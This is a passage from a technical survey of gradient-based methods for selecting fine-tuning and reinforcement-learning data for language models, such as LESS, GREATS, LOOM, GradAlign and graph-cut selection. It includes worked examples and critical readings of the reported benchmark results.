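Without a warm-up, LESS was hardly better than random selection. A model without a warm-up has no Adam averages, so the researchers used plain gradients for it. This explains only a small part of the drop, because selection with plain gradients still averaged 49.7 after a full warm-up. Gradients from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, also gave an average of 46.2. The model apparently needs some training on this particular pool, not just instruction tuning in general. Xia and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a mismatch between the pool and the model's earlier training data, but they don't establish this.

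A warm-up on 5% of the pool achieves almost three-quarters of the improvement that a full warm-up does. A full warm-up requires training on the whole pool before selecting from it, which defeats much of the purpose of selection.

Using one checkpoint instead of four cuts gradient computation and storage to a quarter, but loses almost half the gain over random selection. Xia and colleagues think this is because gradients change a lot at the start of instruction tuning. The result may not hold for other models. With GIST on Llama-3.2-3B, Min and colleagues got better results from the first checkpoint alone than from all four.

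A smaller projection needs less storage but saves little time, because the gradients still have to be computed. Scores rise steadily with projection size, but each comes from a single run with a full warm-up. The run with 8,192 numbers averaged 49.7, while the warm-up experiment gave 50.5 for what seems to be the same configuration. That 0.8-point gap is almost as large as the gap between 2,048 and 8,192 numbers, so the evidence that 8,192 is better is weak. However, even 1,024 numbers clearly beat random selection.

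### Storing fewer bits

Storing each number with fewer bits also shrinks the store. *QLESS* (Ananta, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2025) rounds the projected gradients to 8, 4, 2 or 1 bits instead of 16. With one bit, only the sign of each number remains, and the store shrinks from 16.5 to 1.0 gigabytes.

If two gradients have a cosine of $c$, the signs of their random projections have a cosine of about $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(c)$. This increases with $c$, so storing only the signs preserves the expected ranking. But for small cosines, the signal shrinks by about a third while the noise stays the same. Making up for that takes about 2.5 times as many numbers, though each takes one bit instead of 16.

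On Qwen2.5-7B, the average benchmark score was 71.3 with 16-bit gradients, 70.7 with one-bit gradients and 70.4 with random selection. On Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 66.2, 65.9 and 64.7. Ananta and colleagues conclude that one-bit gradients are often as good as 16-bit ones. But the test can't detect much damage, because LESS with 16-bit gradients was only 0.9 points better than random selection on Qwen and 1.5 on Llama, and the standard deviations for Llama were above 2 points. On Qwen, two bits did slightly better than four or eight, probably by chance.

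Research on influence functions provides stronger evidence for one-bit storage. Heo and colleagues replaced random projection with directions learned from the training gradients, then stored only the sign of each projected value. On GPT-2, their method predicted the results of retraining better with 96 kilobytes per example than other compression methods did with 1,536. For a model with 32 billion parameters, it reduced each gradient from 62.4 gigabytes to 116 kilobytes.

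The learned directions also take up space, though. For the 32-billion-parameter model, each of the more than 400 layer components needs its own matrix of about one gigabyte. A store for 270,000 examples would take only 31 gigabytes, much less than the matrices. Learned directions make more sense for a pool of many millions of examples, because the matrices don't grow with the pool.

### Keeping some parameters instead of projecting all of them

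Random projection is meant to preserve the similarities between full gradients, which is useful only if those similarities are informative. Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, tested whether the gradients of a few well-chosen weight matrices would work better. They used a model with 1.2 billion parameters and 113 weight matrices, and 988 of its fine-tuning examples. Another language model paraphrased each example, and they tried to find the original among five similarly worded candidates by comparing gradients.

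In a harder version, the researchers paraphrased only the instruction and let the fine-tuned model write a new answer. They then added weight matrices one at a time, always choosing the one that improved accuracy most.

| Gradient used | Paraphrased example | New answer from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Full gradient | 0.993 | 0.218 |
| Selected weight matrices | 0.998 | about 0.36 |

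Random projection reproduced the similarities of the full gradients almost perfectly in the easier version, but was less accurate than the selected matrices in both versions. It also preserved the uninformative parts of the gradient. The 0.36 is probably somewhat optimistic, because the search picked the matrices by their accuracy on these same examples.

Hinterleitner and colleagues also report that selection took about 4 hours and random projection took over 900. This comparison doesn't apply to LESS, because even their smallest projection kept about 12 million numbers per example (1% of the model's parameter count), roughly 1,500 times as many as LESS keeps.

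Selecting matrices can't replace projection in a large store either. In the paraphrase test, accuracy peaked with just under 5% of the parameters, which could still be up to 60 million numbers per example. One could select matrices and then project their gradients, but the experiment didn't test this. It also measured how well gradients identify a paraphrased example, not how useful the selected data are for training.

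### Scoring with a smaller model

The time needed to compute gradients depends mostly on the size of the model that computes them, which doesn't have to be the model trained on the selected data. Xia and colleagues used Llama-2-7B to select data for the larger Llama-2-13B and for Mistral-7B, a model from another developer. The table shows averages over the three benchmarks.

| Model trained | Random | Selected by Llama-2-7B | Selected by the model itself |
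|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 51.1 | 54.0 | 53.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 57.1 | 59.4 | 59.4 |

Selecting examples with Llama-2-7B worked at least as well as selecting them with the model being fine-tuned. Xia and colleagues say selections should transfer if the inner products between examples are roughly equal in both models, and they take these results as evidence that this is so. But they didn't compare the inner products directly, and the results could also be explained by the two models choosing different examples that are equally useful.

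Transfer failed when Xia and colleagues used three models from Pythia, an older family of open models, to select training data for Llama-2-7B. On TyDiQA, Llama-2-7B scored 48.7 with data chosen by the 14-million-parameter model, 53.0 with data chosen by the 410-million-parameter model and 51.7 with data chosen by the one-billion-parameter model. It scored 52.7 with random data and 56.2 with its own selection.

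Within the Pythia family, selection worked better, but mainly with the largest selector. The average score across five Pythia models was 12.4 after training on random data, 13.3 with data chosen by the 14-million-parameter model, and 17.9 with data chosen by the one-billion-parameter model. Xia and colleagues call the smallest model an effective selector, but its advantage over random data is small and each result comes from a single run.

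Nayak and colleagues tried using more recent small models to select fine-tuning data for Llama-2-7B. SmolLM and SmolLM2 each have 135 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as Llama-2-7B, so calculating their gradients should take roughly a fiftieth of the compute. On all five target tasks, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on their selections worked at least as well as fine-tuning it on random data. With larger budgets, data chosen by small selectors beat Llama-2-7B's own selection on three of the five tasks.

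Pythia-160M, which is slightly larger than SmolLM and SmolLM2, often did no better than random selection, so size alone doesn't determine whether a small model is a good selector. The amount of pretraining doesn't explain it in a simple way either. SmolLM2 had seen 2 trillion tokens and SmolLM 600 billion, but each was the better selector on some tasks.

A large model from another family is not a safe choice either. *SPICE* (2026), which describes another gradient-based selection method, reports that Llama-2-7B selected poor data for Qwen2-7B. Small models from the same family as the target worked well, even for targets with more than 70 billion parameters. Given these findings and the Pythia results, a small, recent model from the target's family is the best first choice, but it is still worth comparing its selection with a random one.

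### Compressing the target model

Model families come in only a few sizes, and a small model may learn differently from a larger one in the same family. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces IPROX, a two-stage method that builds the small model from the target model itself.

The first stage replaces each weight matrix $W$ with a product $AB$ of two thinner matrices. The standard method, truncated singular value decomposition, keeps the entries of $AB$ as close as possible to those of $W$. In a test on a small network, this preserved the loss fairly well, but the ranking of examples by influence deteriorated much faster than the loss did.

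IPROX instead measures how much the approximation error $E=W-AB$ matters for actual examples. If $h$ is the input to the layer and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss at its output, the error changes the loss by about $\delta^{\top}Eh$. IPROX makes the average square of this change small:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta^{\top}Eh)^2\big]\approx\big\lVert C_\delta^{1/2}\,E\,C_h^{1/2}\big\rVert_F^2$$

Here $C_h$ and $C_\delta$ are the averages of $hh^{\top}$ and $\delta\delta^{\top}$ over a sample of examples, and the squared norm on the right is the sum of the squared entries. Errors count more in directions where the inputs are large and the loss is sensitive. This directly limits the change in the loss. Chen and colleagues prove that it also limits the average change in influence, but only under assumptions about how smoothly the gradients vary.

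In the second stage, IPROX briefly trains the compressed model to imitate the target. One part of the training objective matches the gradients for $A$ and $B$ to those the target's gradient implies. The other keeps the compressed model's output probabilities close to the target's. The two stages together use 1% of the pool.

To test the method, the researchers selected 5% of Dolly, one of the four collections in the LESS pool, and fine-tuned four target models on it. The table shows average scores on MMLU, BBH and TyDiQA, with the size of the model used for selection in brackets.

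| Target model | Selected by the target | Existing small model | Smallest IPROX model | Largest IPROX model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.1 | 47.3 (1B) | 47.5 (1.3B) | 49.0 (2.5B) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 45.2 | 44.1 (1B) | 45.7 (1.6B) | 47.1 (3B) |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.7 | 63.8 (1.7B) | 64.2 (1.5B) | 65.3 (3.1B) |
| Qwen2-7B | 61.2 | 59.1 (1.5B) | 60.4 (3.3B) | 61.6 (5.8B) |

The IPROX model beat the existing small model every time, but it was usually the larger of the two. It was smaller only for Qwen3-4B, where its advantage was 0.4 points. A selection of about 750 examples is also small enough for chance to matter, and the main comparison omits both random selection and the variation between runs.

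For three of the four targets, the largest IPROX model selected better data than the target did. IPROX is designed to reproduce the target's influence scores, so a perfect copy would only have matched the target. Either these differences are noise, or the target's gradients are not the best guide to useful data. Either way, a higher benchmark score is not evidence that a proxy has reproduced the target's scores more accurately.

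The second stage matters most when compression is strong. Removing it lowered the TyDiQA score from 39.8 to 35.3 with the smallest IPROX model for Llama-3.2-3B, and from 41.0 to 39.3 with the largest.

Computing the scores took about 90 minutes with the full Llama-3.2-3B, 40 minutes with the existing one-billion-parameter model and 43 to 51 minutes with IPROX, including the time to build it. Much larger time savings are unlikely. The layers that convert tokens to vectors and back don't compress well, and Chen and colleagues cite work in which model quality fell sharply once the matrices were reduced below about 10% of their original rank. IPROX also starts from a target model that has already been through the warm-up, so it doesn't reduce the time spent on that step.

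## Computing scores while the model trains

Methods such as LESS score the pool once, before the final training run begins. But an example's score depends on the model's parameters, which in turn depend on the examples selected as training proceeds. In the two-weight model at $w=(1,0)$, candidate A has an inner product of 2 with the test gradient, and candidate C has 0.5. Four steps on A at a learning rate of 0.1 move the first weight to about 1.44. The model has then nearly learned A, so A scores 0.15 and C scores 0.16, but a ranking made at the start would still put A far ahead.

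LESS scores examples at several stages of a warm-up run, but that run trains on a random sample of the data. The alternative is to compute scores during the main training run. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how quickly the rankings change and how much compute the extra scoring takes.

### How fast rankings go stale

Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, measured how long stored gradients stay useful. Their main pool had 5,000 general instructions from Dolly and 5,000 grade-school math problems from GSM8K, which was also the target task. They trained Qwen3-4B on a random 7% of Dolly and saved a checkpoint every 40 steps. They scored the pool with candidate gradients from an earlier checkpoint and query gradients from a later one, and checked how many of the later checkpoint's true top 1,000 examples these scores recovered. The table shows the results for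 one random draw of the pool.

| Candidate gradients from | Query gradients from | Share of top 1,000 recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Step 40 | Step 80 | 63% |
| Step 40 | Step 120 | 60% |
| Step 80 | Step 120 | 86% |
| Step 80 | Step 160 | 74% |
| Step 80 | Step 320 | 69% |

Rankings changed most at the start of training. From step 80 to step 120, the rank correlation between old and new scores was between 0.952 and 0.991 across seven combinations of model, pool and target, but the old gradients still missed 10 to 22% of the top 1,000. From step 40 to step 80, the correlation was 0.91, although more than a third of the selection had changed. The correlation is computed over all 10,000 candidates, so it barely reflects changes among the few that are close to the cut-off.

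Rankings may change faster than this in practice. Only the candidate gradients were old, whereas a ranking made before training has old query gradients too. The circularity arises when the model trains on the examples with the highest scores, but this model was training on random Dolly data. The learning rate also followed a linear schedule, which normally brings it close to zero by the end of a run. The shorter run lasted only 132 steps, so the model may have changed little between steps 80 and 120.

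Su and colleagues use these results to avoid recomputing every gradient. Their method scores the pool with the old candidate gradients, recomputes the gradients of the top 30%, and uses a straight-line fit to put the remaining old scores on the same scale as the new ones. If every adjusted score is accurate to within $\varepsilon$, a candidate whose score is more than $\varepsilon$ below the cut-off can't belong in the selection, so it doesn't need a new gradient.

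Between steps 80 and 120, this method recovered the exact top 1,000 in all seven settings, while refreshing a random 30% recovered 89 to 92% in the two settings reported. The method also cut the time for computing candidate gradients with Qwen3-4B from 3,936 to 1,087 seconds. The saving starts with the second selection, because the first needs gradients for the whole pool.

Reproducing a ranking exactly also reproduces its faults. The top 1,000 contained no Dolly examples, and a model trained on them solved 26.3% of the GSM8K test problems, compared with 38.9% after random selection. When Su and colleagues set quotas for each source and prompt length, the model solved 55.3% with all gradients recomputed and 51.0% with the partial refresh. That 4.3-point gap is about one standard deviation of the scores across training runs on identical data, but the partial refresh also scored lower each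 time they retrained both models.

### Inner products without gradients

Computing a separate gradient for every example at every training step would be far too slow. But a score depends only on the inner product of two gradients, which can be calculated for most of a language model's layers without forming either gradient.

A linear layer multiplies its input $a$ by a weight matrix $W$. Let $b$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the weights is then the outer product $ba^{\top}$, a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $b_ia_j$. For a second example with input $a'$ and output gradient $b'$, the inner product of the two weight gradients is

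$$\sum_{i,j}(b_ia_j)(b'_ia'_j)=(a\cdot a')(b\cdot b')$$

For example, take $a=(1,2)$, $a'=(3,1)$, $b=(1,-1)$ and $b'=(2,0)$. The two weight gradients are

$$ba^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\-1&-2\end{pmatrix},\qquad b'a'^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}6&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives 6 + 4 + 0 + 0 = 10. Multiplying the two dot products gives the same answer, $(1\cdot3+2\cdot1)(1\cdot2+(-1)\cdot0)=5\times2=10$. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, this shortcut takes about 8,000 multiplications instead of 16.8 million. The inner product for the whole model is the sum of the inner products for its layers.

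Training already computes every quantity in the formula, each $a$ in the forward pass and each $b$ in the backward pass. If the query examples go into the same batch as the training examples, a single backward pass yields the inner products for every pair.

With text, each example has an input and an output gradient for every token, and its weight gradient is the sum of the tokens' outer products. The inner product therefore becomes a sum over all pairs of tokens, one from each example:

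$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{t'=1}^{T'}(a_t\cdot a'_{t'})(b_t\cdot b'_{t'})$$

The number of pairs grows with the square of the text length. Wang, Wu and colleagues calculate in *GREATS* (2024) that for two texts of $T$ tokens and a layer with $d_1$ inputs and $d_2$ outputs, the method saves memory only if $2T^2<d_1d_2$. For a square layer of size 4,096, the limit is about 2,900 tokens. The identity also holds for LoRA's added matrices, which are linear layers too, but they are much smaller, so their limit is lower. For a LoRA matrix of rank 128 in that layer, it would be 512 tokens, and forming the gradients directly is better for longer texts.

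The identity fails for Adam because Adam scales each parameter separately, so the sum no longer splits into two inner products. Methods that use the identity therefore usually score examples as if the model were training with plain stochastic gradient descent.

### In-Run Data Shapley

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, used the identity to track each example's contribution during training. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a payoff among players according to how much each one adds, on average, to every group it could join. Applying it to training data normally means retraining a model on many subsets, but their method, In-Run Data Shapley, applies it to single training steps. The players are the examples in the minibatch, the payoff is the fall in query loss, and an example's total value is the sum of its values over the steps that used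 it.

With the first-order prediction, an example adds the same amount to every group it joins, so its Shapley value at each step is the learning rate times the inner product. Summing these values over all steps gives the step-by-step TracIn score, which TracInCP only approximates from checkpoints.

A second-order version includes the curvature of the query loss. If $g_z$ is the gradient of example $z$, $g_q$ the query gradient, $H_q$ the Hessian of the query loss and $\mathcal{B}_t$ the minibatch, the value of $z$ at step $t$ is

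$$\phi_t(z)=\eta_t\,g_q\cdot g_z-\frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\,g_z^{\top}H_q\sum_{z'\in\mathcal{B}_t}g_{z'}$$

In this formula, the step sums the gradients in the minibatch instead of averaging them. The new term lowers the value of an example whose gradient resembles others in the same minibatch. In the two-weight model, a step on A alone at a learning rate of 0.1 gives A a value of 0.18, which is the actual fall in test loss. If the minibatch contains two copies of A, each gets 0.16. These values add up to 0.32, which is again the actual fall. The first-order version would give each copy 0.2. The correction applies only within a minibatch, so a copy used at another step does not affect it.

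On GPT-2, the first-order prediction of the change in loss was generally off by less than 10% and the second-order one by less than 4%. The first-order version ran at nearly the speed of ordinary training, and the second-order version took about twice as long.

The researchers then trained GPT-2 on about 10 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text. About 16% of the texts had a negative second-order value. Retraining without them reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps, slightly better than filtering with influence functions. But the scores were available only after a complete run, so the shorter run saves computation only if someone intends to train again.

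The values also changed during training. For a query text about mathematics, general web pages had a positive value in the first few steps, then a negative one, and finally one near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns basic language from general text early on, and that such text becomes less relevant later. The largest changes came early, as in the fine-tuning experiment by Su and colleagues.

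In-Run Data Shapley needs the query examples before training starts. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that the method therefore can't be used when the query examples are chosen only after training. The scores can then be approximated from saved checkpoints, but this brings back the problems of TracInCP. The requirement matters less for choosing fine-tuning data, because the target task is usually known in advance.

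### GREATS: choosing within each batch

GREATS uses the same inner products to select the examples for each training step. It draws a batch of candidates, gives each a starting score of $\eta_t\,g_z\cdot g_q$, and picks the one with the highest score. It then lowers the scores of the remaining candidates according to how similar they are to the one just picked, and repeats until it has picked half the batch.

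The reduction should be $\eta_t^2\,g_z^{\top}H_q\,g_{z^*}$, where $z^*$ is the candidate just picked. To avoid computing the Hessian $H_q$, GREATS replaces it with the identity matrix. The reduction then probably has very little effect. At the learning rate of 0.00002 used for MMLU, a candidate's inner product with $g_{z^*}$ would have to be 50,000 times larger than its inner product with the query gradient to cancel its score. In practice, the method must be close to picking the candidates with the highest first-order scores in each batch.

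Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 5% of the LESS pool, keeping two examples from each batch of four and using only five query examples. Average accuracy on nine MMLU subjects was 54.2%, compared with 50.4% for training on all four examples. The subject scores are all even whole-number percentages, which suggests 50 questions per subject. If so, the difference is about 17 questions out of 450. With Mistral-7B on TyDiQA, selection scored 55.0% and training on full batches scored 54.3%. The researchers describe the improvement on downstream tasks as often minor, although loss on test examples fell clearly faster with selection.

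In a test on GPT-2, GREATS processed 71.3 examples per second, about 6% fewer than the 76.2 of regular training. When it computed every gradient separately, it processed 4.2 per second. Discarding half of each batch doesn't halve the work, because every candidate still goes through the forward and backward pass.

GREATS was compared with other ways of choosing examples within a batch, so its experiments don't show whether scoring during training works better than selecting a subset beforehand with LESS. *Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training* does compare offline selection with a method that adapts during training. This method, ADAPT, keeps every example but changes each one's learning rate as the model develops, and it did better than offline selection with the same amount of computation. However, ADAPT sets these rates using similarity-based quality signals, so the result supports adapting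 to the model during training more than it supports using gradient inner products.

### Using the batch as its own query set

Without a query set, one can look for a subset whose gradient matches the whole batch's. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains why this rarely beats training on the whole batch. A perfect match would only reproduce the full-batch step. The comparison is also biased, because each example's own gradient is part of the average it is compared with. An example with a large, noisy gradient therefore appears to match the batch well, mostly because its gradient is being compared with itself.

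Their remedy is to compare each example only with the others. For a batch of $B$ examples, the score becomes

$$c_j=\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{i\neq j}g_i\cdot g_j$$

Suppose A, B and C from the two-weight model form a batch at $w=(1,0)$.

| Candidate | Average including itself | Average over the others |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| C | 0.125 | 0.125 |

B's gradient is at right angles to A's and partly opposed to C's. B still ranks above C if its own gradient is included in the score, but ranks last if it is left out.

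The resulting method, LOOM, keeps 64 of 128 candidates at each step and gives them different weights. It forms the LoRA gradients explicitly and scales them as Adam does. The table shows average accuracy over four tasks and four runs, with one model fine-tuned per task. UDS selects data using the model's outputs and embeddings instead of gradients.

| Examples used at each step | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
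|---|---|---|
| All 128 | 54.2 | 68.5 |
| Random 64 | 52.6 | 66.8 |
| Best method matching the whole batch | 54.2 | 68.5 |
| GREATS | 54.6 | 68.9 |
| UDS | 56.0 | 70.2 |
| LOOM | 56.5 | 70.9 |

Putting each example's own gradient back into its score lowered LOOM's average on Llama from 56.5 to 53.7, so most of LOOM's advantage comes from leaving that gradient out. Keeping all 128 examples and only reweighting them gave 56.6, so the benefit comes from giving noisy examples less weight rather than from training on fewer examples. When the researchers replaced 20% of the answers with answers to other prompts, 3.6% of the examples LOOM selected were corrupted, compared with 9.8% for GREATS. LOOM increased the time per step by 5.4%. UDS came within a point of LOOM on both models and was faster than regular training.

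The comparison with GREATS gives LOOM an advantage, because each model was trained and tested on the same kind of task. The other 127 examples in a batch were therefore a good sample of the target task, whereas GREATS had five query examples. Chen and colleagues also tried a mixed training pool with separate target tasks, which is closer to the problem LESS addresses. There GREATS scored higher on TyDiQA, LOOM scored higher on MMLU and BBH, and their averages were within 0.2 points. Scoring examples against both the rest of the batch and the query examples worked best. Agreement with the rest of the batch shows that an example is typical of the pool, which is useful only if the pool resembles the target task.

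### Choosing problems for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers to a problem and receives a reward for each, for example 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. There may be no reference solution whose loss one could compute. Yang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *GradAlign*, replace the gradient of the loss with an estimate of how the parameters should change to raise the expected reward. For $k$ sampled answers $o_1$ to $o_k$ to a problem $p$, the estimate is

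$$g(p)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\hat A_j\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o_j\mid p),\qquad \hat A_j=\frac{r_j-\bar r}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $\pi_\theta(o_j\mid p)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $o_j$, $r_j$ is its reward, and $\bar r$ and $\text{std}(r)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the gradient is zero and the problem gets no useful score.

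GradAlign ranks problems by the cosine between this gradient and the average gradient of a small query set. The researchers prove that, with rewards of 0 or 1, the expected gradient points in the direction that raises expected accuracy fastest. A high score therefore predicts a gain in accuracy, without assuming that lower loss means better answers. The proof doesn't extend to other rewards, because dividing by the standard deviation can change the direction, for example when the possible rewards are 0, 1 and 3.

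The model's answers change as it learns, so GradAlign samples new answers and rescores the problems every 10 training steps. In the standard set-up, it scores 5,120 candidate problems using 16 answers to each, and keeps 1,280. It then samples 128 answers to each of those 1,280 problems for training. Scoring adds about 65% to the computation, far more than GREATS or LOOM adds.

The researchers tested it in three situations, each with a different kind of poor training data:

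- **Random rewards.** Half of the math problems gave rewards by coin flip. At the start, 18% of the problems GradAlign selected were of this kind, rising to 30% by step 100. Qwen3-8B reached an average of 44.4% on competition problems, compared with 37.2% for random selection. Choosing problems that the model solved about half the time led to only 15.2%, because coin-flip rewards look exactly like such problems.
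- **A rare target task.** Only 12% of the pool came from the target task, a number puzzle called Countdown. GradAlign's first selection was 93% Countdown, and the model solved 34.0% of the test puzzles, compared with 10.4% for random selection. Ten query problems were enough to reach 32.7%.
- **Low-quality web data.** On a large collection of problems from the internet, average test accuracy was 47.1%, compared with 45.0% for random selection.

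The web data are the closest to ordinary use, and the gain there was the smallest. The published tables give no variation between runs.

A gradient estimated from a few sampled answers is also much noisier than the gradient of a fixed reference answer. Yang and colleagues computed each problem's score twice from separate samples, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.30 with 32 answers per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512. If the errors in the two scores are independent, a single score's correlation with the true score is the square root of the correlation between the two. That is about 0.55 with 32 answers, and most of the experiments used only 16.

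Noise of this size makes the score of any single problem unreliable, but a selection of 1,280 problems can still be much better than average. The noise is also another reason to use the cosine because, as with short answers, it can inflate an inner product in either direction but tends to pull the cosine toward zero. In the coin-flip test, the cosine separated good problems from corrupted ones more clearly than the inner product did, and selecting by it produced a more accurate model.

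## From scores for single examples to a training set

An influence score describes the effect of training on one example, but fine-tuning uses thousands. Selecting the candidates with the highest scores assumes that their effects add up. In the two-weight model at $w=(1,0)$, one step on candidate A at a learning rate of 0.1 should lower the test loss by 0.2, so two steps should lower it by 0.4. The loss actually goes from 0.5 to 0.32 and then to 0.23, a fall of only 0.27. The second step has less effect because the first brings the model closer to A's answer, which shortens A's gradient from 2 to 1.2, and because it leaves less test loss to remove.

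Xia and colleagues concede that duplicates get too much credit. They also point out that the first-order prediction can be accurate only if the examples in a batch barely affect one another. Methods that model these interactions exist, but Xia and colleagues consider them too computationally demanding for language models.

Real fine-tuning shows signs of the problem too. Nayak and colleagues found that the query loss sometimes leveled off or rose as they added more of the best-matching examples. If the effects of these examples added up, the loss should have kept falling.

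Selecting by score alone also tends to fill the training set with near-copies. Two candidates that differ by a few words have almost the same gradient, and so almost the same score for every query example. If one is selected, the other usually is too. Many instruction collections contain groups of such examples because their makers filled the same templates with different content.

### Turning a table of scores into a set

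Scoring produces a table with a row for each candidate and a column for each query example. Suppose there are two query examples and four candidates, of which we can select two.

| Candidate | Query 1 | Query 2 |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| E, a near-copy of D | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| F | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| G | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Below are six ways to choose a training set. Nayak and colleagues compared five of them, and the sixth, graph cut, comes from *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues, 2026).

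- Highest score for any query: give each candidate its best score in any column, and keep the candidates with the highest values. LESS uses this rule, after averaging the query examples within each subtask. It selects D and E, which are of little use for query 2.
- Round-robin: go through the query examples in turn, each time taking the highest-scoring candidate that is still available. This selects D and G.
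- Nearest neighbors with equal weights (KNN-Uniform): for each query example, divide one unit of weight equally among the $K$ candidates with the highest scores. Add up each candidate's weights and keep the candidates with the largest totals. With $K=3$, this selects D and F, which receive weight from both queries.
- Nearest neighbors adjusted for density (KNN-KDE): do the same, but give less weight to candidates that have many close neighbors in the pool. D and E then count for about half each. The selection is again D and F, but with a budget of three this rule would add G, while KNN-Uniform would have a tie between E and G.
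- Unbalanced optimal transport (UOT): treat each query example as a pile of weight to move onto the candidates, at a cost that rises as the cosine falls. Find the cheapest plan and keep the candidates that receive the most. This selects G and D.
- Graph cut: add candidates one at a time, each time choosing the one with the highest total score over all queries after subtracting a penalty for similarity to the examples already chosen. Suppose the penalty is half the cosine, and D has a cosine of 0.99 with E, 0.4 with F and 0.1 with G. The rule then selects D and F.

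In their use of UOT, Nayak and colleagues fixed the weight of each query example but left the candidates' shares almost free. With their settings, a query example gives each candidate a weight roughly proportional to $e^{50c}$, where $c$ is the cosine, so a candidate whose cosine is 0.01 higher gets about 65% more weight.

Round-robin and UOT give every query example some influence on the selection, but they do little to keep out near-copies. With a budget of three, both would add E. Only KNN-KDE and the graph cut penalize near-copies directly.

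### Which rule works best

To compare selection rules, Nayak and colleagues calculated LESS scores with Llama-2-7B for a pool of about 198,000 examples and changed only the rule. They selected 500 to 10,000 examples for each of five target tasks: BBH, TyDiQA, grade-school math (GSM8K), programming (Codex) and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They fine-tuned the model three times on each selection.

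Round-robin tended to produce the best task scores at small budgets, while UOT and KNN-KDE did better at large ones. UOT also had the lowest query loss on three of the five tasks. The highest-score rule consistently did worse than the others on three tasks, and at large budgets it often had the highest query loss. Nayak and colleagues suggest that it picks examples close to only some of the query examples.

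Part of any weakness in LESS may therefore come from its last step rather than from the gradients. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LESS, because Nayak and colleagues left out the averaging within subtasks. This omission makes no difference on TyDiQA, which has only one query example per language.

Similar patterns appeared on some tasks with four newer models. For example, round-robin was again best on BBH with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. But when the pool was instead 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct, a more recent collection, no rule was consistently best at either small or large budgets. The best rule seems to depend at least as much on the pool as on the budget.

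### Why selection might matter less at large budgets

Nayak and colleagues also prove a theorem about the advantage of selection over random choice. It compares a random sample with the subset of the same size that is closest to the query set. The distance between two sets is the average distance the examples in one would have to move to match the other.

According to the theorem, the advantage in test loss is, with high probability, at most a constant times the sum of four terms. Two terms reflect how far a random sample tends to be from the pool it came from, and they shrink as the budget grows. The other two are the distance between the whole pool and the query set and the distance that remains between the best subset and the query set.

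The theorem assumes that the training loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction and has a single minimum. It also assumes that training reaches that minimum, that the test loss changes at a limited rate as the parameters move, and that similar examples have similar gradients. The training loss of a neural network isn't strongly convex, because it has many flat directions.

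Even if the assumptions held, the theorem would only give an upper bound on the advantage, and a smaller upper bound doesn't prove that the advantage itself is smaller. The bound also barely shrinks as the budget grows. Its main shrinking term is proportional to $B^{-1/d}$, where $B$ is the budget and $d$ is the number of dimensions. With the 8,192 dimensions used in LESS, raising the budget from 500 to 10,000 lowers this term by only 0.04%. If the gradients effectively varied in 10 dimensions, it would fall by 26%. Nayak and colleagues note that the effective dimension could be much lower than 8,192, but they don't measure it.

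A simpler explanation is that a large random sample already contains some of the best examples. A random sample of 10,000 from a pool of 198,000 includes about 25 of the top 500 examples, while a random sample of 500 includes about one. A larger selection also has to include lower-ranked examples.

In their experiments on MMLU-Pro, the gap in loss between random choice and the LESS selections did shrink as the budget grew. But other results point the other way, including those of Zhao and colleagues on MMLU with Llama-2-7B:

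| Share of the pool selected | Random | LESS | QSGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 45.0 | 45.2 | 47.9 |
| 1% | 45.9 | 46.3 | 48.5 |
| 5% | 46.5 | 50.2 | 51.1 |

QSGS is a graph-cut method. The advantage of LESS over random choice, measured in accuracy rather than loss, grew from 0.2 to 3.7 points as the budget increased, so a smaller budget doesn't always make selection by score more valuable.

### Penalizing similar examples

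The graph cut in QSGS looks for the subset $\mathcal{S}$ with the highest value of

$$f(\mathcal{S})=\sum_{z\in\mathcal{S}}\text{Rel}(z)-\lambda\sum_{\substack{z,z'\in\mathcal{S}\\z\neq z'}}w(z,z')$$

where $\text{Rel}(z)$ is the candidate's total score over all query examples, $w(z,z')$ measures the similarity of two candidates' gradients, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This function is submodular, which means that adding an example to a set never gains more than adding it to a smaller part of that set would. For functions of this kind, there are randomized algorithms that are guaranteed to reach a fixed fraction of the best possible value. Zhao and colleagues use a simpler greedy procedure and don't claim the guarantee for it.

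The main tests of QSGS used 0.5% of the LESS pool, about 1,350 examples. QSGS beat LESS in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, by 1.6 points on average. On MMLU, its lead over LESS shrank from 2.7 points at a 0.5% budget to 0.9 points at 5%, as one would expect if redundant examples do the most harm when the budget is small.

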